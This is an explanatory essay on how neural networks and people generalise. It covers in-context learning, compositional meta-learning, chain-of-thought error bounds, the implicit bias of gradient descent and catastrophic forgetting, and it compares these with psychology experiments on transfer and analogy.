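They also tested trained networks on linear functions whose outputs contained random noise with a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5. The best method for such data, ridge regression, penalises large weights, and the penalty should be stronger when there is more noise. Its ideal strength is λ = dσ²/N, where *d* is the number of inputs, σ the standard deviation of the noise and *N* the number of examples, so the noisier data need a penalty 25 times as strong. A single transformer came close to the lowest possible error at both noise levels and did better than ridge regression with any one fixed penalty.

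The proofs establish that suitable parameters exist, but they don't show that the trained networks got their good scores by this procedure, and Yadlowsky and colleagues didn't look inside their networks to check. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) comes closer to showing how trained networks work. It constructs transformers that first convert the inputs into a more useful representation and then do linear learning on that representation, and it reports several of the same high-level mechanisms in trained networks.

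A set of 20 weights is a very limited mental model, since it can be used to make predictions but is of little use for explaining or planning. Still, these experiments refute the idea that optimising one set of parameters must produce only one model of the data. They are weaker evidence about the producer of specialists, because the training data included every kind of function the network had to select from.

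### Combining is harder than choosing

Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested functions that the training data had not supplied. They trained a transformer on straight lines and on waves, this time with a single input, and it predicted new lines and new waves well. Then they gave it examples from a weighted sum of the two,

g(x) = a · line(x) + (1 − a) · wave(x),

with *a* between 0 and 1. When *a* was close to either end, so that *g* was almost a line or almost a wave, the predictions were reasonable. In the middle they became erratic, and the examples in the input did nothing to justify them. The network could use either model, but it couldn't add them together.

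Waves with unusual frequencies gave a similar result. The frequencies in training averaged 1, and fewer than one in ten million, or about 100 of the billion examples, lay below 0.01 or above 5. The network handled uncommon frequencies but failed on those almost absent from training. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on any ability to generalise.

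This is the most useful evidence so far on step 4 of the argument about machine learning. It shows a network with two models and no means of composing them. But the network had 9.5 million parameters, which is tiny compared with language models, and it had learned only from numbers. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to train a version that handled the numbers as a language model handles words, but couldn't get it to learn. They also point out that with ordinary language, it is hard to say what a mixture of two families of tasks would be.

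The training never required the network to combine anything, either. A network that could add lines to waves would have had the same loss as one that couldn't, just as our two tug-of-war networks had the same loss whether they used total or average weight. Other researchers have found that networks do compose when given practice at combining or allowed to write down intermediate steps, although on problems other than lines and waves.

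### Practice at composing

A child who knows how to skip can follow an instruction to skip backwards or to skip twice around a cone. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this ability to combine known parts in new ways, and so can't be good models of the mind. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) set out to show that an ordinary transformer can acquire this ability.

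They began by testing people on a made-up language whose instructions stand for rows of coloured circles. In such a language, "dax" might mean a red circle, "dax fep" three red circles and "zup" a yellow circle. You could then work out that "zup fep" means three yellow circles without having seen the two words together. Twenty-five participants studied 14 instructions with their answers and then answered 10 new ones. Some of the new instructions called for more circles than any answer the participants had studied.

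Lake and Baroni trained the network by meta-learning. Each training episode had its own randomly generated grammar, a few study examples and some new instructions to carry out. Because the meanings of the words changed between episodes, memorising them was useless. The only way to reduce the loss in the long run was to get better at extracting meanings from the study examples and combining them. For the test, they froze the parameters and gave the network the task that people had done.

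| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Answers exactly right | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Right when the answer was longer than any in the study examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that turned each word into exactly one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with one function word that kept the circles in the order of the words | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network's scores come from sampling, which sometimes produces an answer other than the most probable one. When the researchers took the most probable answer each time, the network got everything right. These results come from the most systematic of ten training runs, so a typical run would do somewhat worse. Instructions that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the network (a correlation of 0.79 over the ten instructions).

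Lake and Baroni built in part of the network's resemblance to people by replacing the correct answer in some training episodes with a typical human mistake, about as often as people had made it. A network trained only on correct answers predicted people's responses less well. The original network's accuracy is therefore more impressive than its human-like errors. Meta-learning clearly mattered, because a transformer that learned the task without it matched people far less well, as did one that practised only copying answers from its study examples.

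The network predicted people's answers about as well as a hand-written program that used the true grammar and made human-like slips. It predicted answers better than the program on a more open task, in which 29 other participants guessed the meanings of seven instructions without any examples. Seventeen of them gave each word its own circle and kept the circles in the order of the words. The network gave people's most common answer in 65% of its attempts and reproduced some of the less tidy patterns. For this task, too, it had trained on people's responses, but not those of the participants it had to predict.

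Lake and Baroni also tried the method on two standard benchmarks, which require actions or logical formulas instead of circles. They concentrated on the parts that test new words and new combinations of words, where error rates fell below 1%. The network still failed on the parts that require longer outputs or more deeply nested sentences than its training had included. It had learned to put a new word into a familiar pattern, and in the experiment with circles it even inferred some rules that were not in its training, but it could not extend the patterns themselves. People can usually follow a sentence with one more "that the cat chased" without having practised sentences of that length, at least with pencil and paper.

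*Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes meta-training as giving a network a prior over tasks, or expectations about which tasks are likely before it sees any examples. This helps to explain both the success and the failure of Lake and Baroni's network. Its training episodes taught it to expect languages in which words combine by rules, and it used the study examples to infer which language it had been given. It failed on much longer sentences, which the episodes had not led it to expect. Researchers also chose the range of grammars, so what Roitblat calls the debt remains, but now covers a whole family of problems.

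The same kind of training has also reproduced an effect of trial order on human learning. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a meta-trained network could work out rules from a few examples and apply them to combinations of colours and animals that the examples had left out. Like people, it did better when related trials came in a block than when they were mixed with others.

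Lake and Baroni's network is a model of what adults can do, and they do not claim that children acquire the skill in this way. It shows that a standard network can compose, which Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted, but not whether ordinary experience gives a learner enough of the right kind of practice.

### Repeating one step

A network can also combine skills it has learned by solving a problem in steps and writing down each result, as language models do in chain-of-thought. Suppose a network has learned to translate English into French and French into German, but has never seen English translated into German. It can translate an English sentence into French, then translate its own French into German. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) attributes success on such unfamiliar problems to the reuse of one transition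 model, a learned procedure that takes the current state of the problem to the next.

They ask how errors build up over a chain of *T* steps, each of which adds *k* words. The network learns from examples of single steps and never sees a complete chain. Let R_i be its average loss on step *i*, measured when everything written so far is correct. The reasoning then goes like this:

1. Follow the chain to the network's first mistake. Everything before it is correct, so R₁, …, R_T tell us all we need to know about how often first mistakes occur.
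2. The network always writes the word it rates most probable. If it writes a wrong word, the right one must have had a probability of at most 1/2, and the charge of −log *p* was at least log 2, or about 0.69. Averaged over the *k* words of the step, the loss was at least (log 2)/k.
3. So the network can make a mistake at step *i* in at most a fraction (k/log 2) R_i of cases. Otherwise the average loss would be higher than R_i.
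4. Adding up these fractions limits how often the whole chain can go wrong. Liang and colleagues also cap the loss at a value *B*, which limits how much each failure can cost.

This gives

R_chain ≤ (Bk / log 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T).

For example, if each step is one word and the average loss per word is 0.01, a chain of nine steps goes wrong in at most 13% of cases.

The network has only a limited number of examples to learn from, say *n* for each step. Liang and colleagues therefore split the sum of the R_i into two terms:

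R_chain ≤ (Bk / log 2) · [ Σ R_i(ψ*) + E ], where E grows in proportion to √(T/n).

Here ψ* is the best single-step predictor that a network of this design could be. The first term is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, summed over the steps, and it may grow in proportion to *T*. The second term, *E*, is the extra error from learning from a finite sample. If each step had its own predictor, each would have an extra error of about 1/√n, for a total of T/√n. A shared predictor learns from all nT examples, so its extra error is about 1/√(nT) per step and √(T/n) in total. Ignoring constants, with nine steps and 900 examples per step, the total extra error is 0.3 for separate predictors and 0.1 for the shared one. On this analysis, using one model for every step is an advantage.

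To test the idea, Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on chains of operations such as reversing a row of symbols or removing duplicates from it. They compared networks that wrote out each step with networks that gave only the final answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training data | Steps written out | 3-step test | 5-step test | 7-step test | 9-step test |
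|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Single steps | No | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Chains of 3 | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Chains of 3 | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| Chains of 3 and 5 | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Chains of 3 and 5 | No | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

Writing out the steps greatly improved the network's accuracy and let it use an operation in long chains after training on that operation only by itself. When reversal never appeared in the longer training chains, the network still solved 87% of the nine-step problems, against about 6% without the written steps. But when the researchers left the current input and the list of remaining operations out of the written steps, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%.

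The steps of a long chain also seem to differ in difficulty. The network trained on single steps got 91.8% of three-step problems right. If every step were equally hard and errors were independent, it would have got 0.918³, or about 77%, of nine-step problems right, but it got only 22%. This is probably because a nine-step problem begins with a longer list of operations than the network had ever seen, so even its individual steps are partly out-of-distribution. Liang and colleagues allow for this with an extra term for each step, which measures how far the steps in the test differ from those in training, and their guarantee weakens as that difference grows.

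Their test also lists the operations for each problem in order, so the network has to carry them out but not choose them. A person who thinks of colouring the mutilated chessboard faces a different task, because nothing on the board suggests that colour matters. Repeating a learned step explains how a network can carry out a long plan made from familiar parts, but not how it could come up with the plan. The analysis leaves out systems that learn by reinforcement or search through alternatives during the test, and these might be able to do some of the planning.

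### Shared parts in networks and brains

The experiments described so far infer composition from what networks get right and wrong. Neuroscientists have also looked for reusable parts in a network's activity. Many use recurrent networks, which carry activity forward from one moment to the next and so can hold information in memory.

In a typical set of tasks, the network receives an angle and must later report either that angle or the opposite direction. The angle either stays visible or disappears before the response, which makes four tasks in total. A network could learn four unrelated solutions, or it could learn one way of remembering an angle and one way of reversing it, and combine them as needed.

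Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied networks trained on a set of tasks. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* describes the set as 15 tasks, with part of the input indicating which task to perform. A dynamical motif is a pattern in how activity changes over time that performs part of the computation, such as holding an angle steady. According to *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, Driscoll and colleagues found that a single network shared motifs between tasks and between different periods of the same task. Training optimised only for correct responses, so the network developed the shared motifs without anyone designing them.

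In 2025 Tafazoli and colleagues reported something similar in monkeys, in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*. The monkeys switched between three tasks that overlapped in the judgment they required, about an object's shape or its colour, and in the eye movements used to respond. A neural subspace is a set of patterns in the joint activity of many neurons. The researchers found that tasks shared one subspace when they required the same judgment and another when they required the same responses. When the task changed without warning, the monkeys gradually worked out which one now applied, and their brains engaged the matching subspaces as they did so. This looks much like LeCun's configurable engine, on a very small scale.

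Hasson and colleagues give a reason to be careful with results like these. A flexible network that fits tasks built from a few separate factors will show those factors in its activity, whether or not it would divide up the world in the same way outside the laboratory. The tasks in both studies combined parts that the researchers had chosen, and the networks and monkeys had practised the tasks at length. Practised tasks could also share parts simply because sharing makes learning them more efficient. Stronger evidence would come from a new task that needs an unpractised combination of the old parts, or a part that none of the earlier tasks contained.

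## The case that the learning rule is at fault, not the number of models

Networks and monkeys that have practised a set of tasks can share parts between those tasks, but this doesn't show how well they would learn something new. Sutton thinks current networks learn new things badly because of the rule that trains them, gradient descent. If he is right, building a system out of many models won't help much, since each one would learn by the same rule and have the same weakness.

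### Good and bad generalisation

Sutton pictures a learner in one world, whose states can be anything from a chess position to a wet bend in the road. Training in one state changes what the learner does in others, and in his interview with Patel he called this influence generalisation whether it helps or not. A toddler who burns a finger on one stove generalises well by keeping away from all stoves, and badly by refusing to enter any kitchen.

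Neural networks generalise all the time, because they use the same parameters for every state. When they generalise well, Sutton credits researchers, who try many representations and keep those that work. Roitblat makes a similar point about human contributions, but thinks machines lack a way to choose problem formulations, while Sutton thinks they lack an algorithm for finding representations that transfer.

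Patel offered mathematics as a counterexample. Early language models could hardly do basic sums, and later ones solve Olympiad problems that require many different techniques. Sutton replied that if only one solution gets the problems right, a network that finds it hasn't generalised. He uses the word only for cases where several solutions would fit and the learner picks a good one. He added that nobody really knows what is in a language model's training data, so it is hard to say how new a problem was to the model.

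The point about training data is fair, but the rest of Sutton's reply fails on his own definition. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 sums. It could learn to add, or store the 1,000 answers and guess the answers to any other sums. If it has room to store the answers, both solutions fit the training data perfectly. So if it gets new sums right, it has found the good solution when a bad one was available. This part of the reply therefore works only for networks too small to memorise their examples.

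Patel also mentioned programming, where many designs meet the same specification and models have been getting better at producing ones developers like. Sutton again credited the people who fiddle with a system until it generalises well.

### Two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also sees generalisation as the basic problem. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". One of his examples is a model that may do very well on difficult tests, but fixes a bug in a program by introducing a second bug, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

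To explain this, Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves all the problems, memorises all the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel and Sutskever expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models are like the first student, only more so, because developers gather every competition problem they can find and generate more.

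Sutskever suspects that developers also narrow the training without meaning to. After pre-training, they train models by reinforcement learning in purpose-built environments. A team that wants impressive results at launch may take its ideas for these environments from the evaluations the model will face, and scores then improve more than usefulness does. This would matter less if models generalised well, since practice for one test would help with other work too. This is an informed guess, based partly on what he had heard about other companies.

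The comparison leaves out what the second student did before the 100 hours. When Patel asked, Sutskever answered that such students have "it", which doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the student had spent years on mathematics and puzzles. Evolution might also have prepared people for some kinds of learning, and Sutskever thinks it probably did for vision and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people may have a better general method of learning. The argument isn't decisive, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as judging quantities and finding one's way. Sutskever has ideas about what the better method is, but said he couldn't discuss them.

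### What gradient descent prefers

Sutton's claim is easier to test than Sutskever's, because we can ask which solution gradient descent finds when several fit the data. Researchers call a preference for certain solutions an implicit bias when it comes from the training algorithm rather than the loss. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out this bias for a very simple network, which multiplies each input by a parameter and adds the results.

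We can see the effect with two tug-of-war matches. For each match, the network receives the left side's lead in weight, in tens of kilograms, and its lead in practice, in years. It computes a score

s = a · (weight lead) + b · (practice lead)

and gives the left side a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is above one half when *s* is positive. The loss is the usual −log *p*. The left side won both matches:

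- in match A it was 5 kg heavier and had 1.5 more years of practice, so the inputs are (0.5, 1.5)
- in match B it was 15 kg heavier and had half a year more practice, so the inputs are (1.5, 0.5)

Many choices of (a, b) fit both match results. Only weight matters with (1, 0), only practice with (0, 1), and both count equally with (1, 1). Even (1, −0.2), which makes practice a slight handicap, fits both.

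Suppose training starts at (2, 0). The scores are 1 for match A and 3 for match B, so the network gives the winner 73% and 95%. With this loss, each match pushes the parameters in the direction of its own inputs, and the strength of the push is the probability that the network gave to the losing side. The total push is

0.27 × (0.5, 1.5) + 0.05 × (1.5, 0.5) ≈ (0.21, 0.43).

So *b* grows about twice as fast as *a*, and the network's output begins to depend on practice. As the two scores converge, so do the two pushes, and equal pushes add up to a multiple of (2, 2). The loss never reaches zero, so both parameters keep growing, but their ratio approaches one to one.

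This is the maximum-margin solution. If we plot the matches on a graph, the points with a score of zero form a line between predicted wins for the left and predicted wins for the right. The margin is the distance from that line to the nearest training match. It is about 1.41 for (1, 1) and only 0.5 for (1, 0). Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction from any starting point, provided that the steps are small enough and some choice of parameters gets every training example right. After *t* steps the parameters are

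w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest list of parameters that gives the correct side a score of at least 1 in every example. Here it is (0.5, 0.5). The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the growing first term eventually swamps it. This can take a very long time, because log *t* only doubles between a thousand steps and a million.

Gradient descent therefore does favour some solutions that fit over others, and favouring a large margin often works well. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that standard theorems connect large margins with good performance on new data. In our example, a new match that resembles A will probably have the same winner. The weight-only rule would change its prediction if the left side's weight lead were a little over 5 kg smaller than in A. Changing the maximum-margin rule's prediction would take a larger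 difference, whatever its direction.

These theorems assume that the new data come from the training distribution. Suppose that in a match from another league, the left side is 12 kg heavier but has a year less practice, so the inputs are (1.2, −1). The rule (1, 1) gives a score of 0.2 and picks the left side. If we had measured practice in half-years, match A would have been (0.5, 3) and match B (1.5, 1), and the maximum-margin direction would have been (1.5, 1). The new match would be (1.2, −2), its score would be 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, and the network would pick the right side. Changing only the unit reverses the prediction, and we can't tell from the training matches which prediction is correct.

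This supports a weaker version of Sutton's argument. Gradient descent has a preference, but the solution it reaches depends on how researchers represent the problem and on other choices they make. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, didn't converge to the maximum margin in their test, and they extended their theorem to deep networks only in special cases. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that convergence to the maximum margin fails for losses that shrink too slowly as the score rises.

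*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) compares gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws parameters at random until some of them fit the training data. The comparison uses matrix factorisation, a simple stand-in that theorists use for neural networks. Guess and check generalised worse as the networks got wider, and the researchers proved that gradient descent can do better. But guess and check generalised better as the networks got deeper. Generalisation therefore depends partly on the architecture, which people design, and partly on the learning rule, which Sutton says contributes nothing.

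### How new learning overwrites old

Sutton's stronger evidence is catastrophic interference, where training a network on something new destroys earlier skills. He regards it as a clear case of bad generalisation, because training in some states worsens the network's behaviour in others.

We can see how this happens by adding a third input to the tug-of-war network. This input equals the weight lead in canoe races and zero in tug-of-war, and it has its own parameter, *c*. After learning tug-of-war, the network has parameters (2, 2, 0). We then train it on a single canoe race, in which the left crew was 10 kg heavier, had practised as long as the right crew, and lost.

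The inputs are (1, 0, 1), so the score is 2 and the network wrongly gives the left crew an 88% chance. Gradient descent lowers the score by changing each parameter in proportion to its input, so *a* and *c* fall by equal amounts and *b* does not change. The score reaches −2 when the parameters are (0, 2, −2). The table compares this solution with another. The percentages are the left side's chances when it is 10 kg heavier and equally practised.

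| | Parameters (a, b, c) | Tug-of-war | Canoe race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the canoe race | (2, 2, 0) | 88% | 88% |
| After gradient descent | (0, 2, −2) | 50% | 12% |
| Another solution | (2, 2, −4) | 88% | 12% |

The network now ignores weight in tug-of-war. If training continues, *a* becomes negative and the network starts predicting that the lighter side will win. Changing only *c* would have fitted the canoe race equally well without harming the tug-of-war predictions, but the loss included no tug-of-war matches, so it didn't penalise the change to *a*.

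Much the same thing happens in language models. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained a small one on eight examples until its loss on them was almost zero, and its loss on unrelated sentences rose by 13.0. When they restricted which changes training could make to the parameters, the model fitted the eight examples just as well, but its loss on the unrelated sentences rose by only 0.13. The model could therefore learn the examples with much less damage to its other abilities, but ordinary training did not find the parameters that allowed this.

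Their restriction, which they call Subspace Tuning, uses the fact that each matrix of parameters in a network amplifies some directions of its input much more than others. Chavan and colleagues protect the strongest 99% of these directions. If ΔW is the change that the optimiser would normally make to a matrix, they replace it with

(I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ),

where V holds the protected input directions, U the protected output directions, and I is the matrix that leaves everything as it is. The two factors remove any part of the change that would affect a protected direction. Periodically recalculating which directions to protect helps the model learn the new task, at the cost of a little more forgetting.

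In tests by Chavan and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning on science problems lowered Qwen3 models' scores on general skills, such as coding and following instructions, by 30 to 40 points. With Subspace Tuning, models with at least 8 billion parameters stayed within about 1% of their original scores and learned the science at least as well. They also trained a model on finance, then pathology, then science. During ordinary training on finance, accuracy fell by 28 points in pathology and 18 in science, while under Subspace Tuning all three skills stayed close to their trained levels. Chavan and colleagues haven't tried longer sequences or models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and they haven't fully tuned the step sizes of the methods they compared.

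Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found much of the damage elsewhere, in the output parameters for words that rarely appear in the new text. A one-line change to the optimiser removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven setups where training was stable. Both results fit Sutton's diagnosis, since the improvement came from changing how one network learns, without adding another.

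### Practice, capacity and Sutton's cure

We can also prevent forgetting without changing the rule. We could have mixed some old tug-of-war matches into the canoe training. A match that the heavier side won would have pushed *a* back up without changing *c*. Researchers call this replay, and it usually requires keeping the old data.

Language models can generate the old data themselves. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on addition, then on reversing digits, then on sorting them, then on addition modulo 1000. Training on each new task wiped out the earlier ones. The forgetting disappeared when they repeated the experiment but had the current model write examples of the old tasks before each new task, and added these to the training data. The loss in such training is L_new + λL_replay, where λ sets how much the old tasks count. Both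 experiments used gradient descent, so the forgetting came from a loss that left out the earlier tasks.

Sometimes a network runs out of capacity. Marek and colleagues trained models on English and Spanish and then tried to improve their Spanish. A model trained on 20 pieces of text per parameter could improve without losing English. One trained on 17,000 per parameter was nearly full, and any improvement in its Spanish made its English worse, even with replay. No learning rule can overcome a lack of capacity, although a better one might use the capacity more efficiently.

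Sutton described a more specific remedy in 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a discussion with Khurram Javed, his former student and Oak Lab co-founder. Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He would give each parameter its own step size and have the system learn those sizes, so that most parameters barely change when a new example arrives. With a tiny step for *a* and a large one for *c*, our network would have learned about canoes without forgetting tug-of-war. He would also keep adding new units with random parameters during training and use gradient descent to determine which are useful. His group's algorithm for this, continual backprop, supplements gradient descent without replacing it. Javed thinks a language model would have to train this way from the start, because it needs to learn the step sizes along with everything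 else. They hope to build such systems over the next couple of years.

Eliminating forgetting would address only part of Sutton's complaint, because a network that kept every old skill could still respond badly to new states.

Others doubt that a deployed system needs to change its parameters at all. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel sets out the argument that if a model's input can hold six months of work experience, the model could learn in context what an employee learns in their first six months. Javed accepts that context is useful, but thinks a model must also update its parameters to keep learning.

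### Would more models help?

A separate network for canoe racing would have prevented the interference in our example, because canoe training couldn't have changed the tug-of-war parameters. Researchers have long used extra networks or extra units in this way, so the number of models does matter for forgetting. But the canoe network would also learn nothing from tug-of-war, even about what the two sports have in common. Each network would still settle on one of the many solutions that fit its own sport. Something would also have to choose which network to use for a new sport, and if it learned by gradient descent, it could generalise badly too.

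The brain makes it harder to separate the learning rule from the number of models. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes how the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that barely overlap, while the neocortex changes gradually. If people avoid catastrophic forgetting because of this division, then having more than one learning system is part of a good learning rule.

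Sutton's ideal agent also learns a mental model of what its actions will lead to and uses it to plan. In the 2026 interview, Javed said that current systems completely lack the ability to form new abstractions, learn world models with them and plan. People who believe that humans build many models could agree with nearly all of that. When the interviewers asked whether one mind with one set of parameters would eventually do everything, Sutton answered that there would be a single design but many minds. Javed explained that the world contains too much for any one system to learn.

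The remaining disagreement is about what to change first, and experiments could help settle it. Chavan and colleagues kept the network and data the same, changed only the update, and measured forgetting. A similar experiment on transfer would compare how well the two versions handle states missing from their training.

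## How general human learning is

When Sutskever says that models generalise far worse than people, he assumes that people generalise well. Goldfeder and colleagues think we overestimate how general our own learning is. If they are right, a theory of human learning has less to explain than most people in this debate assume, and a machine could match people without being able to learn everything.

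### Specialists who adapt quickly

People who call human intelligence general may mean that an ordinary adult can do many kinds of things, such as walking, planning and understanding what they see. Or they may mean that a human being can specialise in almost anything, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues think both claims are circular, because we draw up the list of tasks from things humans do and then find that humans can do them. A list based on what bats do might include navigating by echo.

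Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. Carlsen would lose to programs that are not particularly hard to write, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. Walking, by contrast, feels easy to us but is hard for computers. They explain both cases by evolution, which prepared our ancestors to walk but not to play chess.

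The chess example is more relevant to the level human skill can reach than to its range. Even though a computer can easily beat ordinary people at chess, we would still want to know how they learn it at all, and the same is true of Sutskever's examples of mathematics and programming.

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. They argue that the brain is general in the same way as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Given enough time, memory and data, they say, the brain could learn anything computable.

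Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither universal intelligence nor general intelligence in Hassabis's sense. They take the first to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and the second to mean adapting to any computable task, given the resources. Even if the brain resembled a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, people's limited memory, time and attention would let them handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

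A simple calculation supports them. Suppose you have to learn a rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 40 yes-or-no facts. There are 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. If the rule is arbitrary, you can't infer the answer for one combination from the answers for others, so you would have to see them all. At one a second, that would take about 35,000 years.

A computer would get through the cases faster, but it couldn't predict the unseen ones any better. For every rule that gives yes for an unseen case, another rule matches it on every other case and gives no. Any method of guessing is therefore right half the time, averaged over all possible rules. This is a simple version of the "no free lunch" theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues use to argue that no single learning method is best for every problem. A learner can beat chance on new cases only if it favours some rules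 over others and the world follows the rules it favours.

That rules out a learner that is good at everything, but neither Roitblat nor Chollet claimed that people are good at everything. They want to explain how people cope with so many real-world problems, most of which have far more structure than an arbitrary list of answers. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that humans adapt well to the kinds of task they evolved for, so the disagreement is about how wide that range is and whether it includes tasks such as calculus.

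Pope thinks people can learn a wide range of things. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he replies to an earlier version of the specialist view. Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had said that if humans were fully general, they would be as good at programming as they are at running or throwing. Pope answers that evolution gave people a learning process rather than a set of particular abilities, and biased it towards abilities that helped our ancestors survive. A process selected for one purpose may work well for others. Researchers designed the transformer for language, for example, and almost the same design can learn to recognise images, process audio and navigate games.

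Pope adds that people can direct their own learning. Someone new to a subject can read a book about it, ask other people or run an experiment. The brain also seems flexible, because when people lose a sense, the regions that served it take on other functions.

The transformer comparison makes a general human learning process plausible, but it doesn't show how strong evolution's bias is. It also doesn't show that learning one subject helps much with another. A transformer trained only on text can't recognise a photograph until someone trains it on images. People could likewise have to learn each subject largely separately, even if the same learning process works for almost all of them.

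### What practice carries over

Psychologists have tested how far learning carries over since 1901, when Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth asked people to estimate lengths, areas and weights. They tested each person on one set of objects, gave the person practice on another set, and then repeated the test. During practice, people were told the true size after each guess. The table gives results for lines from *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901). It shows each person's total error after practice as a percentage of their total error before it, so anything over 100% means the person got worse.

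| Person | Lines practised | Error on the practised lines | Lines in the test | Error on the test lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W. | 0.5–1.5 inches | 22% | 6–12 inches | 147% |
| T. | 0.5–1.5 inches | 25% | 6–12 inches | 100% |
| C. | 6–12 inches | 14% | 15–24 inches | 29% |
| N. | 6–12 inches | 10% | 15–24 inches | 81% |

W. became much better at judging short lines and worse at judging long ones, but C. improved almost as much on the test lines as on those she had practised. Before practice, all her errors on the test lines were underestimates. If practice taught her that she tended to underestimate, she could make the same correction for longer lines. Thorndike and Woodworth thought that corrections of this kind were among the habits that could carry over.

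They argued that learning transfers when two tasks share particular elements, such as an idea of how big a square centimetre is. They rejected the idea that practice strengthens a general power of discrimination or attention. Such a power would have improved everyone's test results fairly evenly, but the improvements varied widely. After similar practice with rectangles and triangles, T.'s error on irregular shapes fell to about a third of its earlier size, while W.'s hardly changed.

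The experiments were small and had no comparison group that took the tests without practising. Thorndike and Woodworth described them as a search for general tendencies. The experiments also measured how well people did at the new task, not how quickly they could learn it, so they couldn't have detected faster learning, which is the kind of benefit a producer of specialists might get from practice.

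### Having a solution and not using it

People may not notice a useful element that two tasks share. Suppose a patient has a stomach tumour and the doctors can't operate. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way to it, while weak rays would harm neither. The doctors can aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time, so that only the tumour gets a strong dose. When the psychologist Karl Duncker set this problem, only 2 of 42 people found that answer, and he had prompted both.

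Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a story with the same structure, in which a general wants to capture a fortress where many roads meet. A large force would set off mines on the roads, but small groups can pass safely, so he divides his army and sends the groups down all the roads at once.

In one experiment in Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), 27 students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones for what they thought was a memory test. After a break of three to five minutes, they tried the tumour problem. Twelve of them were told that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of those 12 found the solution with the weak rays. Of the 15 who weren't told this, three found it, and Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of them had really used the story. Memory can't explain the difference, because both groups recalled about three quarters of the story.

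In another experiment, students memorised only the story about the general. Without a hint, 43% solved the problem, and the total rose to 76% after a hint. Some of these students had already spent ten minutes on the tumour problem before they read the story, but they were no more likely to see the connection. According to Pedone (2001), in this and later work by the same researchers, typically about 10% of people solved the problem without the story and 30% solved it with the story, and roughly another 50% solved it after a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, also found that a hint made students significantly more likely to produce the analogous solution.

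The students could match the general to the doctor and the army to the rays, and work out what dividing the rays would mean, but they didn't think to use the story. If people build, choose and combine models, as claimed, then the students had a suitable model in memory and failed to choose it. Yadlowsky and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, was good at choosing between lines and waves but couldn't combine them.

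Having an old model, such as the story, can also stop people from looking for a new one. In one experiment, every student who had read a story got a hint to use it. Of the students who had read no story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue, for example by making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with only 2% of those who had read about the general.

Drawing on such research, Detterman (1993) suggested in *The Case for the Prosecution* that important cases of transfer are probably rarer than volcanic eruptions and large earthquakes. His advice to teachers, which Econlib's *The Return of the Voice of Cold, Hard Truth* quotes, was "if you want people to learn something, teach it to them". On this view, the hard part is finding the relevant knowledge, and the hint made that easier by narrowing the search to three stories, which a student could try in turn. Outside the laboratory,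 anything a person remembers might be relevant, and there is no such hint.

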